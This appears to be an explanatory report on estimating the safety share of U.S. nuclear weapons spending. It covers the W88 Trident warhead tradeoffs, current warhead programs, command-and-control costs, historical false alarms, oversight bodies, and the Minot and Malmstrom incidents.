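The greatest improvement came from retiring old weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, withdrew nuclear weapons from surface ships and ordered the destruction of nuclear artillery shells. Kidder expected that once the older weapons were gone, all remaining warheads except three types on long-range missiles would have electrical isolation and insensitive explosive. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* also attributes much of the progress on the panel's concerns to retirements.

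Taking a bomber off alert costs almost nothing, and a retired weapon no longer needs maintenance, although dismantling it costs money. A safety budget would therefore record hardly any of these measures. A country that spent heavily on modifying its SRAM-A missiles would have had a higher safety share than one that unloaded them from its bombers.

The panel wanted the laboratories to devote more of their existing resources to safety and did not ask for a larger weapons program. It declined to say how safe is safe enough, but its rough test was whether further safety gains would be marginal even after a major commitment of money and a significant sacrifice of military performance. A British minister told the House of Lords that all three members had testified that they considered the arsenal safe (Hansard, 1991), though critics sometimes took their report to mean the opposite.

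### The W88 and the price of added safety

The panel's hardest case was the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II (D5) missile. Space in a submarine's launch tube is limited, so the missile's designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. The motor contained an energetic propellant that can detonate, and the warheads contained ordinary high explosive. The Navy's standard practice was also to load the missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached.

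The panel worried about an accident during loading. If a crane dropped a missile and the third stage detonated, fragments of the motor would hit the surrounding warheads from the side. One-point safety does not cover a warhead struck at several points, which might happen here. The explosive could then detonate and scatter plutonium, or possibly produce a nuclear yield. The Congressional Budget Office's *Rethinking the Trident Force* (1993) put the possible yield in some scenarios at a few tons of TNT, which is small for a nuclear weapon but enough to spread plutonium widely.

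The panel published no probability for such an accident and asked for the data needed to make a credible estimate. The consequences were easier to estimate. The Stanford physicist John Harvey and his colleague Stefan Michalowski expected a release of 10 kilograms of plutonium at the Trident bases near Seattle and Jacksonville to cause between 20 and 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years, according to the Stanford University News Service. Natural radiation would cause about 750 in the same population over the same period. Cleaning up a contaminated city could cost billions of dollars. The panel had reported a minimum of about half a billion for the area contaminated by one warhead.

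Officials considered insensitive explosive for the W88 in 1983 and rejected it. They judged the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handles its missiles at isolated bases and then takes them to sea. They also wanted the missile to carry eight warheads over its full range, and insensitive explosive would have meant giving up one warhead, about 10% of the range, or a modest amount of explosive yield. With a shorter range, a submarine has to patrol closer to its targets, in a smaller area that an enemy can search more easily.

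The panel gave no cost in dollars. The Congressional Budget Office published estimates three years later, most of them from the Navy.

| Change | Estimated cost | Effect on the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive propellant in the third stage | $1.5–2 billion | Loses 100–150 nautical miles of range, less than 4% |
| Less sensitive propellant in all three stages | $9–12 billion | Loses 500–750 nautical miles of range |
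| Removal of the third stage | About $1.5 billion for 700 missiles | Loses 20% of its range with eight W88s |
| Insensitive explosive in the warhead | No separate estimate | Loses one warhead, about 10% of its range, or some yield |

These options work best in combination. Insensitive explosive alone might not be enough, because a detonating third stage could still crush the core of a warhead beside it. A safer propellant alone would leave the ordinary explosive exposed to other shocks. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, therefore looked at packages of changes to both missile and warhead, and concluded that these would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. The Stanford announcement of their study puts the cost at $1.8 billion to $5 billion, with delays of two to five years.

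The Congressional Budget Office expected the planned Trident fleet to cost about $47 billion from 1994 to 2010. Changing the propellant in the third stage would have added 3% to 4% to that cost, and changing it in all three stages would have added 19% to 26%. These are large increases for a single safety improvement, though the fleet is only one part of the nuclear forces.

Whether the smaller change was worth the money depends on what an accident would have destroyed. Suppose the change cost $2 billion and removed the whole risk, and a cleanup would cost $5 billion. Avoiding the cleanup would justify the change only if the chance of an accident over the missile's life were at least 40%, and nobody believed it was that high. But Harvey and Michalowski thought public outrage after an accident could end the entire Trident program. If the loss were $47 billion, a chance of about 4% would be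 enough. Neither calculation includes the value of lives, and counting them would justify the spending at lower probabilities.

Meanwhile, the military argument against the changes was weakening. Harvey and Michalowski calculated that removing one warhead from each missile would recover all the range lost by switching to a safer third-stage propellant. The START II arms treaty, which the United States and Russia had signed but not yet ratified, was likely to remove four of each missile's eight warheads anyway. Harvey and Michalowski thought the Navy could then add safety features without losing any range.

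The need for nuclear tests was a further obstacle. Kidder estimated that replacing the W88 with the W89, which already had all the modern safety features, would take three tests if the new warheads had to reuse old pits. He estimated that it would take 11 to 13 tests to put insensitive explosive in all three types of missile warhead that would otherwise lack it. In 1992 Congress allowed up to 18 more tests before a moratorium at the end of 1996, which was enough for the whole program, but the United States did not resume testing.

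The Navy maintained that its Trident weapons already met every safety criterion and needed no further improvement. However, it changed how it loaded the D5 missile, attaching the warheads only after the missile was in the submarine. According to the Congressional Budget Office, this eliminated the most likely cause of an accident. The change required no new propellant or warhead. The Navy had not yet made the same change for the older Trident missile, the C4.

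When the W88's ordinary explosive began to need replacement, the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Defense and Energy Departments' work on warheads, decided in 2014 to replace it with the same general kind. This spending maintained the warhead but did not add the protection that the panel had asked the government to consider. A future submarine warhead, the W93, will probably have insensitive explosive, according to Physics Today's *Take your pick*. Trident missiles now carry four or five warheads each, which leaves room for a bulkier design.

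If a safer warhead design shortens a missile's range or means it carries seven warheads instead of eight, that loss does not appear as safety spending in any budget. A country that gives up a lot of military performance for safety can therefore have the same low safety share as one that refuses to do so.

### Safety in current warhead programs

Safety costs are harder to separate from other costs in most of today's warhead programs than in the options for Trident. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2026 Congressional Justification* describes the modernization program in one sentence that covers modern components, the replacement of aging parts, and better security and safety.

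The W87-1 is the warhead program most reasonably counted as safety spending. It will replace the W78, one of the three missile warheads that Kidder expected to remain without insensitive explosive once the older weapons were gone. The Department of Energy is still developing it, and asked for $913 million for fiscal year 2027. The department's reasons for the program include better safety, security and use control. But the W78 is also old, and the country needs a warhead for its next land-based missile.

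If the whole program counts as safety, it adds 3.3 percentage points to the safety share of the $27.44 billion warhead account. If none of it counts, it adds zero. Two standard ways of dividing a joint cost lead toward these extremes:

- The incremental method asks how much less the program would cost without the safety improvements. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the estimated cost of the W87-1 was similar to that of reworking the W78. If the reworked W78 would have kept its ordinary explosive, the extra cost of safety might be close to zero. If it would have received the same safety features, the comparison reveals nothing about their cost.
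- The stand-alone method asks what the safety improvements would cost if the country wanted nothing else. A change of explosive requires a different primary, which the laboratories must design, certify and manufacture. Most of the $913 million might be necessary for that alone.

Neither method is wrong. An analyst could also assign a quarter of the program to safety, which would add 0.8 points, but that fraction would be arbitrary.

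The W80-4, a warhead for a new bomber-launched cruise missile, is a weaker candidate even though it costs more. The request for 2027 is $1,048 million, or 3.8% of the account, and the department expects to complete the first production unit that year. The reasons for the program are aging parts, the new missile, insensitive explosive and improved surety. But the W80-1, the older air-launched version, already had electrical isolation and insensitive explosive when Kidder graded it, so new insensitive explosive in the W80-4 mostly preserves an existing protection.

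Replacing a decayed safety feature may still count as safety spending, because the replacement prevents accidents just as the original did. An estimate that includes replacements therefore covers the cost of maintaining safety, not only the cost of improving it. Counting both programs in full gives 7.1% of the account, while counting only what is demonstrably new and separable gives almost nothing.

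The B61-12 bomb raises the same difficulty at a later stage of a weapon's life. It replaces older B61 bombs, several of which already had isolation and insensitive explosive in 1991, so most of the program's cost cannot have gone to adding these features. In fiscal 2026, the department moved the bomb from the modernization program to routine stockpile operations. Its strong links still need inspection and upkeep, but that work is now funded from a general account for maintaining warheads.

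Some safety costs lie outside the warhead programs. The department buys explosives for the B61-13, W80-4, W87-1 and W93 through a separate program that modernizes the production of primaries. An analyst who counted the W87-1 program's entire budget would still miss part of the cost of the warhead's insensitive explosive.

The timing of these programs can also change the safety share when safety itself hasn't changed. Spending on a warhead rises during development and production and falls when the last unit is finished. If the W87-1 counts as safety, the share will drop after production ends, even though all the safer warheads will then be in service. The 2027 request also includes work on a cheaper alternative to strong links. If this work succeeds, the country will spend less on isolating its firing circuits and get the same protection.

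## How much of command and control is safety

Coded locks and safer explosives cost little compared with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry the president's orders to the forces. NC3 accounts for about 21 percent of American spending on nuclear forces, so it adds between zero and 21 percentage points to the safety share of that spending, depending on how much of it counts as safety. NNSA's warhead account includes no NC3 spending.

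### Positive and negative control

Positive control means that an authorized order reaches the weapons and crews carry it out, while negative control means that no weapon is launched or detonated without such an order. Together they apply the always/never rule to the people and networks that command the weapons. Narang (2020) credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the always/never formulation and notes that some states may shift the balance between positive and negative control as a crisis develops.

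Either kind of control would be fairly cheap on its own. A country that cared only about negative control could store its warheads far from its missiles, and one that cared only about positive control could let every crew fire when it saw fit. Having both requires dependable communications. A president who doubts that orders will get through after a surprise attack may give commanders advance permission to launch on their own. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis raises the risk of unintended escalation. A radio link that can survive an attack removes one reason to give them that power, so it helps negative control even though its main purpose is to carry launch orders.

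Most command and control equipment can help either to launch nuclear weapons or to prevent their launch. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft, command posts and ordinary phone lines. The Navy's E-6B aircraft relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles from the air, but its radios could also carry an order to stop. Infrared satellites can show a president that an attack has begun, or that an alarming report from another source is wrong.

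### The cost of NC3

*Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) divides command and control into three parts. Its figures come from the budget request for fiscal year 2025 and the plans behind it.

| | 2025 ($ billion) | 2025–2034 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 3.4 | 35 |
| Communications | 4.0 | 41 |
| Early warning | 6.7 | 78 |
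| All NC3 | 14.1 | 154 |
| All nuclear forces | 65.9 | 817 |
| NC3 as a share of nuclear forces | 21% | 19% |

The ten-year figures exclude $129 billion that the office expects programs to cost over budget, because it does not divide that sum among individual programs. About half of the $154 billion would pay for modernization, such as new command aircraft and satellites. The ten-year estimate for NC3 was 32% higher than the 2023 estimate, largely because the modernization programs were growing or had firmer plans.

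The boundaries of the NC3 category are uncertain. It excludes the new command equipment for 450 missile silos, which the Air Force is buying as part of its Sentinel missile program. It includes only half the cost of warning satellites in low orbit, because they also help missile defenses track their targets. The Congressional Budget Office similarly assigns only 25% of the cost of B-52 and B-21 bombers to nuclear forces, after consulting the people who operate them. Counting these bombers in full would raise the ten-year cost of nuclear bombers from $65 billion to $149 billion. The office divides costs between nuclear and other missions, but it does not divide NC3 costs between safety and fighting.

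### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that analyzes warning data, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false data came from software that simulated an attack during a computer test and somehow got into the live display. Press reports had blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

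Data from satellites and radars exposed the error. Some of these sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command as well as to NORAD, and they showed no launches, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that officers noticed discrepancies within about a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) recommended passing Brown's explanation to the president.

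Brown's account may be too favorable. He told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was underway.

NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office. Even this was partly a joint cost, because NORAD also needed the center to finish a computer upgrade that was years late. A simpler safeguard was a ban on connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned, which must have cost almost nothing.

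The false alarms of 1980 began with a routine check on communications. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines could carry a real warning. These messages had the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May and early June, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On June 3, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

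Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) how officers recognized the error. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no plausible pattern of attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's first repair was a program to catch the fault, but the false data got past it on June 6 and bomber crews started their engines again.

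NORAD switched to a backup computer and later made several more lasting changes:

- The filler messages no longer looked like attack reports.
- Software checked that each outgoing message matched the data behind it.
- A new screen showed NORAD what it was sending to the other command posts.
- The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

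GAO gives no cost for these changes. Its head, Charles Bowsher, later put the cost of fixing the problems of 1979 and 1980 at over $16 million (Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). The test center alone cost about that much, so the other changes were probably cheap. But false reports had not stopped by 1985, and some of the old computers were still in use. In 1989 the Pentagon approved $1.68 billion to complete a much larger modernization of NORAD's computers, according to GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated* (1991). Some of that could be counted as spending to prevent false alarms, but the new computers would also have to process warnings of real attacks.

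The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but missiles would not have come over their horizon for several more minutes. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. The cost of correcting this fault is unknown.

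The American errors were cheap to fix, but officers recognized them quickly only because the country already had independent sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile itself, so one natural event is unlikely to cause false alarms in both. A safety budget that counted only the repairs would omit these sensors, the most expensive part of the protection.

Judgment mattered in all three cases, and it depends on circumstances. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American alarms might have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Officers who expect an attack may find a false report more convincing, even with the same equipment.

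### Two uses for the same warning

In the early 1960s American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, while the satellites of the 1970s could give 25 to 30. A president could use the extra time to check whether the attack was real, or to launch missiles before the attack destroyed them.

The argument for counting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as safety is that it can help prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. More time and more sensors make it easier to discover a mistake. Command posts that can survive an attack make waiting less dangerous. A president who expects to lose all contact with the forces within half an hour has a strong reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. If the command system will still work after an attack, the president can wait until nuclear explosions confirm that the attack is real.

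The opposing argument is that the same systems make it easier to fight a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, traced part of the problem to the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include "launch under attack", firing missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. In his view this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Launching under attack requires fast warning and communications. Bowsher listed "assurance of retaliation" among the purposes of the warning system, along with presidential decisions and the survival of the forces.

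Survivable command posts also have a military use. In the 1980s the Reagan administration paid for more mobile command posts and better protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. According to Cortino and Murphy, it worried about whether the command system would be flexible enough in a large nuclear war and whether it would survive one. A limited nuclear war also requires a flexible, survivable system, since leaders have to strike some targets, spare others and keep control of the weapons they have not used. Leaders who believe they can do this may be more willing to start one. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, warns against reviving dangerous features that Cold War planners considered necessary.

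A Soviet system called Perimeter shows how closely safety and the ability to retaliate can be connected. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter would let a few officers in a deep bunker send launch orders if they lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. This gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But Perimeter did this by automating much of the process and removing people who might have noticed an error.

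Which argument is right depends heavily on the war plan, not only on the hardware. A false alarm is unlikely to start a war if a country plans to wait out an attack, though it may send bombers into the air. If the country plans to launch within minutes, a false alarm could be catastrophic, so accurate warning becomes essential to safety. Some of the spending on ruling out false alarms therefore offsets a danger that the prompt-launch option creates. Giving up that option would cost little money, but the country would risk losing many of its land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

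### Measuring whether orders get through

U.S. Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapons requires the military services to quantify positive control by estimating the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and complete every step needed to carry it out in time. Those steps include checking that the order is genuine and operating the coded locks. The period runs from the transmission of the order to the release of the weapon. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a redacted copy that his organization, the Nautilus Institute, obtained through a freedom of information request.

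The instruction also sets standards for particular links. Launch aircraft must be able to reach missile silos by radio, and Strategic Command grades each missile wing on a year of results. A success rate of 99% is satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable.

These figures have limits even as measures of positive control. Strategic Command leaves the crew and communications estimate out of its calculation of whether a warhead will reach its target. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and carrying out the order. The combined probability is about 77% (0.90 × 0.85), but the war plan would use 90%. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, argued in 1987 that no single number could describe communications during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover at different times. Hayes concludes that precise peacetime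 scores may give presidents an "illusion of control" and make them more willing to use nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, Hayes observes that analysts have mostly assumed more NC3 is automatically better.

The released parts of the instruction contain no matching measure of negative control, such as the probability that a crew would act on a false order or that a false warning would lead the president to give a genuine one. This does not mean that officials neglect these dangers, since the instruction is about how well weapons would perform in a war, and the classified directive on command-and-control safety may cover them.

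Negative control is also much harder to measure than positive control. Testers can measure positive control by sending practice orders and counting how many arrive, and about 300 in a row without a failure would support a claim of 99% reliability. Mistaken launches, like accidental detonations, should be too rare for testers to estimate their frequency by counting.

Near misses provide some evidence. Hart and Goldwater report how often American officers held formal conferences to evaluate warning data in 1979 and the first half of 1980:

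| Type of conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Routine, mostly to evaluate harmless sensor readings | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officials | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

The system filtered out nearly all false indications at a low level. But only four cases came close to reaching the president, so the fact that none did is weak evidence that the system was reliable. Even if each case had a 50% chance of reaching the president, there would be about a 6% chance that none would. The data were also incomplete, because NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers until June 1980.

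Commanders have a regular measure of positive control but no comparable public measure of negative control. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. A manager can use a measure like this to show what an extra billion dollars bought, but it is much harder to show that the money prevented a launch. This difference may tilt spending toward positive control, although nothing in the public budget proves that it does.

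### Three ways to divide the $14.1 billion

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has the same joint-cost problem as a new warhead with safer explosive, but on a larger scale. An analyst could divide the cost between safety and other aims according to the stated purpose of the spending, by estimating what the country would still buy without the safety aim, or by splitting it equally.

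| Rule | Assumption | Safety spending ($ billion) | Share of nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose, broad | All of NC3 exists for "safe and secure operation" | 14.1 | 21% |
| Stated purpose, narrow | NC3 has four equally weighted purposes, and only ruling out false alarms is safety | 3.5 | 5% |
| Still bought without the safety aim, low | Safety alone pays for one project a year the size of NORAD's test center | 0.06 | 0.1% |
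| Still bought without the safety aim, high | A third of early-warning spending exists only to check other sensors | 2.2 | 3% |
| Equal split | NC3 has two aims, positive and negative control | 7.1 | 11% |

The **stated purpose** rule is the easiest to apply and the easiest to manipulate. The broad version takes its wording from the Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046*, which says that these systems "enable the safe and secure operation of nuclear forces". The office's 2025 report says that they let operators communicate with the forces, issue commands, detect attacks and "rule out false alarms". Although the two reports describe much the same systems, their wording gives safety shares that differ by a factor of four if the four purposes in the 2025 report are weighted equally. That weighting is also arbitrary, since no budget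 reports what each purpose costs.

The incremental method from the W87-1 example counts only the spending the country would drop if it cared less about safety, which comes closer to a real decision. Suppose the United States wanted only to retaliate and accepted a higher risk of launching by mistake. It would still need satellites to warn its bombers, and aircraft and radios to carry its orders. It might give up some message checks, test facilities and duplicate sensors, though the duplicate sensors also have military value because an enemy would have to disable both kinds. The low estimate assumes one project a year like the $16 million test center, which would cost about $60 million in today's prices. The high estimate is a guess at how much early warning the country could do without.

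The stand-alone method gives a higher figure. If the country kept its option of prompt launch but cared only about avoiding mistakes, it would probably want most of the early-warning system to check whether an attack was real. That could justify up to $6.7 billion, or 10% of spending on nuclear forces. If it gave up prompt launch, it would need much less.

**An equal split** between positive and negative control has no evidence behind it except that both aims matter. The result also depends on the number of aims: counting the survival of bombers and missiles as a third would reduce the amount assigned to safety from $7.1 billion to $4.7 billion. The Congressional Budget Office counts half the cost of low-orbit satellites as nuclear, but those satellites have two identifiable missions, whereas positive and negative control often depend on the same message, such as a coded order that gives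 a crew its instructions and shows that they came from the president.

The rule based on what a government would still buy is the most informative for judging how much it pays for safety, because it isolates spending that only safety explains. Under the assumptions here, the rule gives a low figure for NC3, between 0.1% and 3% of spending on nuclear forces.

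## Safety reviews, reliability testing and the people who handle weapons

Locks, switches and sensors protect people only if technicians install them correctly and crews follow the rules for them, so the United States pays for a lot of checking. Most of the cost is salaries, paid from the budgets of the plants and military units where the checks are done, which makes it even harder to total than the cost of hardware.

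### Who checks and who can stop work

| Check | What it covers | Who can stop work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive safety study | Assembling, dismantling, testing and moving weapons at NNSA sites | NNSA's site manager or the contractor | NNSA |
| Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group | A complete military system, such as a bomber with its bombs | The military service, on the group's advice | Defense Department, with experts from NNSA's contractors |
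| Military surety inspection | How a unit handles and guards its weapons | The unit's higher command | Defense Department |
| Two-person rule | Any task close to a weapon | Either person | The site or unit |
| Personnel Reliability Program | The fitness of each person with access to weapons | The commander, who can suspend a person at once | Defense Department |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Public and worker safety at nuclear weapons sites | Nobody, because the board only advises | Its own appropriation |

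Nuclear explosive safety studies cover some of the riskiest work on a weapon, such as when technicians take it apart at the Pantex Plant in Texas. The U.S. Department of Energy's surety order requires two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of events that could end in a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the explosive. For an electrical test, one safeguard might be a tester that cannot deliver a dangerous current, and the other a strong link that stays open. A group of specialists judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If they are, NNSA's site manager can approve the work. If the second safeguard is missing, only the head of NNSA can approve the work, and only if other measures make it safe enough. The contractor that runs the plant can also refuse work it considers unsafe.

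The rules have favored the most cautious person when specialists disagree. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2020), replaced in August 2026, required a site to stop work on a weapon, and in the surrounding facility, if the weapon was no longer in a condition that the written procedures covered. Two specialists from the plant and an engineer from the design laboratory made that decision together. If they couldn't agree that the weapon was normal, the site had to treat it as abnormal. Such a stoppage can be expensive, but its cost appears as slower production, not as safety spending.

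The armed services have their own reviewers. A Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group studies a system before the service deploys it and periodically afterward, and drafts the safety rules that crews must follow. Surety inspectors check individual units by watching crews handle weapons, testing the guards and reading maintenance records. A unit that fails inspection can lose its certification for nuclear work until it passes.

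The two-person rule requires two people who each know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,750 of them, so a second person at a post staffed around the clock adds about five salaries.

Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, officials review a candidate's background and medical records before granting access to nuclear weapons, and supervisors and colleagues must report later signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking or debt. NNSA's sites have a similar Human Reliability Program. In 1975 the military removed about 5,000 of the roughly 120,000 people in its program, or 4%. That could mean that supervisors were watchful or that the initial screening was poor.

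### A safety board with one member

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after revelations of unsafe work at weapons plants. The board reviews the places where workers assemble and dismantle weapons, but it has no role in weapon design. In October 2025, for example, it completed an investigation into workers' allegations about quality checks on parts that keep weapons safe while technicians at Pantex work on them, and identified 19 possible improvements.

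The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. Congress gave the board $42 million for fiscal 2024 and the same amount for 2025. That is about 0.2% of the $19.9 billion that NNSA requested for its warhead account for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024).

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, which it has lacked since January 2025. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that another member's departure in October 2025 left Patricia Lee as the only member. GAO had warned in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that a single member would have limited authority. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would essentially be limited to nonbinding advice. At its November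 *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the Arms Control Association still listed the lack of nominees among its complaints about the White House.

The board's budget still pays for oversight, since its staff visit sites and write to the department. But the board can no longer require the secretary to formally accept or reject its advice, and its budget does not reflect that loss.

### Six missiles at Minot

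On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber to be flown to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear ones. None of the airmen who took the missiles out of storage, moved them or loaded them checked them properly. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which all had dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day, and sat there for hours before airmen unloading it noticed the real warheads. By then, nobody had known where the six weapons were for about 36 hours.

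The warheads were W80-1s, whose insensitive explosive and electrical isolation made a nuclear detonation very unlikely even in a crash. Theft was the greater danger, because preventing it depended mostly on people who did not know the warheads were there.

The Air Force removed several commanders and withdrew reliability certification from about 65 airmen. A Defense Science Board task force under Larry Welch, a retired general, concluded that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining since the Cold War ended. Minot had also stored nuclear and nonnuclear missiles together. In May 2008 the same bomb wing failed the security part of a surety inspection, during which inspectors found a guard playing a game on his phone. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads the following month, after investigators also found that the service had mistakenly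 shipped fuzes for nuclear missiles to Taiwan.

The money that followed is hard to separate from ordinary military spending. In 2009 the Air Force established Global Strike Command to run its bombers and land-based missiles, and added a second B-52 squadron at Minot. The command can enforce better discipline and the squadron gives crews more time to practice nuclear work, but both also strengthen the force. The most direct remedies, such as separate storage and checking each missile properly, were cheap.

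Welch's task force returned to the subject in 2011 and found real improvement, but thought inspections had become excessive. Units put so much effort into preparing for inspectors and avoiding minor faults that they had less time to fix underlying problems. More spending on inspection could therefore have made the weapons less safe.

### The exam scandal of 2014

In January 2014, investigators looking into illegal drug use found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. They eventually implicated about 100 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated a perfect score as a condition for promotion. Officers who could have passed honestly cheated to get 100%, so commanders could learn very little from the scores about who knew the job.

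Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews, one by Pentagon officials and one by retired commanders, including Welch. Both described an overworked force with old equipment and a culture of micromanagement. Crews at three missile bases had shared a single set of tools for attaching warheads and sent it from base to base by FedEx. The reviewers also said the Personnel Reliability Program had become so burdensome that airmen could lose time on duty over routine medical care, which gave them a reason to avoid the doctor.

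Hagel said in November 2014 that the department was spending $15 billion to $16 billion a year on its nuclear forces and would need about 10% more in each of the next five years. Measured against the existing budget, the increase totals roughly $8 billion. Much of it was for staffing, maintenance and equipment, including replacements for the old helicopters that carried guards to the missile fields. The helicopters are for security, but a new set of warhead tools is mainly for keeping missiles ready to launch.

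GAO examined the follow-up in 2016 and 2017 and found that the department had set up a system to track the reviewers' recommendations and had carried out many of them. But officials often lacked good measures of whether the changes had solved the original problems. Morale and honesty are much harder to assess than the number of tools bought.

### How NNSA checks old weapons

Surveillance is the routine examination of weapons already in the stockpile. NNSA returns a sample of each type to Pantex, where technicians take the weapons apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of aging. They send some parts to laboratories for tests that may destroy them. They also rebuild some weapons without their nuclear material, and the military drops or launches these to see whether everything else works in flight. If a test reveals something unexpected, engineers investigate the cause, how many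 weapons have the fault and whether it matters.

The traditional sample was 11 weapons of each type a year. If one weapon in ten has a defect, the chance that at least one of 22 weapons examined over two years will have it is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

Random sampling can reveal a hazard that aging creates in a whole type of weapon, but it will probably miss a rare manufacturing mistake. If a defect affects one weapon in a thousand, the chance of finding it is only about 2%. That is acceptable for reliability, since a few duds would hardly affect a war plan, but much less reassuring for safety, because a single weapon with a faulty barrier could cause a catastrophe.

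Some discoveries concern both safety and reliability. The W47, a warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, had a safety device consisting of a wire inside the core that prevented a nuclear explosion until a mechanism pulled it out. In the 1960s engineers found that the device could jam because the wire tended to become brittle and break. Perhaps three-quarters of the warheads would have failed in a war. The Navy paid to repair the safety device so that the warheads would be more reliable.

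Testing can also be dangerous. Pantex uses electrical testers to check that certain safety components work, but a faulty tester could send stray electricity into a weapon. For this reason, the Department of Energy's 2020 order prohibited redundant electrical tests on nuclear explosives, with narrow exceptions.

The results of surveillance go into an annual assessment, which President Clinton started in 1995 and Congress later wrote into law. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command each report on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to be sure. They send their reports to the secretaries of defense and energy, who forward them to the president. The directors cannot take a weapon out of service themselves, but a president would find it hard to ignore a written warning from one of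 them.

### Would the work continue if accidents were impossible?

Officials usually mention safety and reliability together. In the NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), maintaining "the safety, security, and reliability of the stockpile" is a single mission. A useful way to separate them is to ask whether the government would still do a piece of work if accidents, theft and unauthorized use were impossible.

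| Work | Would it continue? | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests without nuclear material | Yes | Reliability |
| Checking that a strong link closes on the right signal | Yes | Reliability |
| Checking that a strong link stays open in a fire | No | Safety |
| Examining aging explosive | Yes, to see whether it still performs | Both, since the same sample may show that it has become easier to set off |
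| Nuclear explosive safety studies | No | Safety |
| Two-person rule and personnel screening | Mostly not | Safety and security |
| Annual assessment | Yes | Mostly reliability |

The two rows on strong links show why a budget line is too coarse to measure spending on safety. In the same week, the same engineers may test whether a switch closes, for reliability, and whether it stays open, for safety. Only a record of their hours would show how much of the work was for safety.

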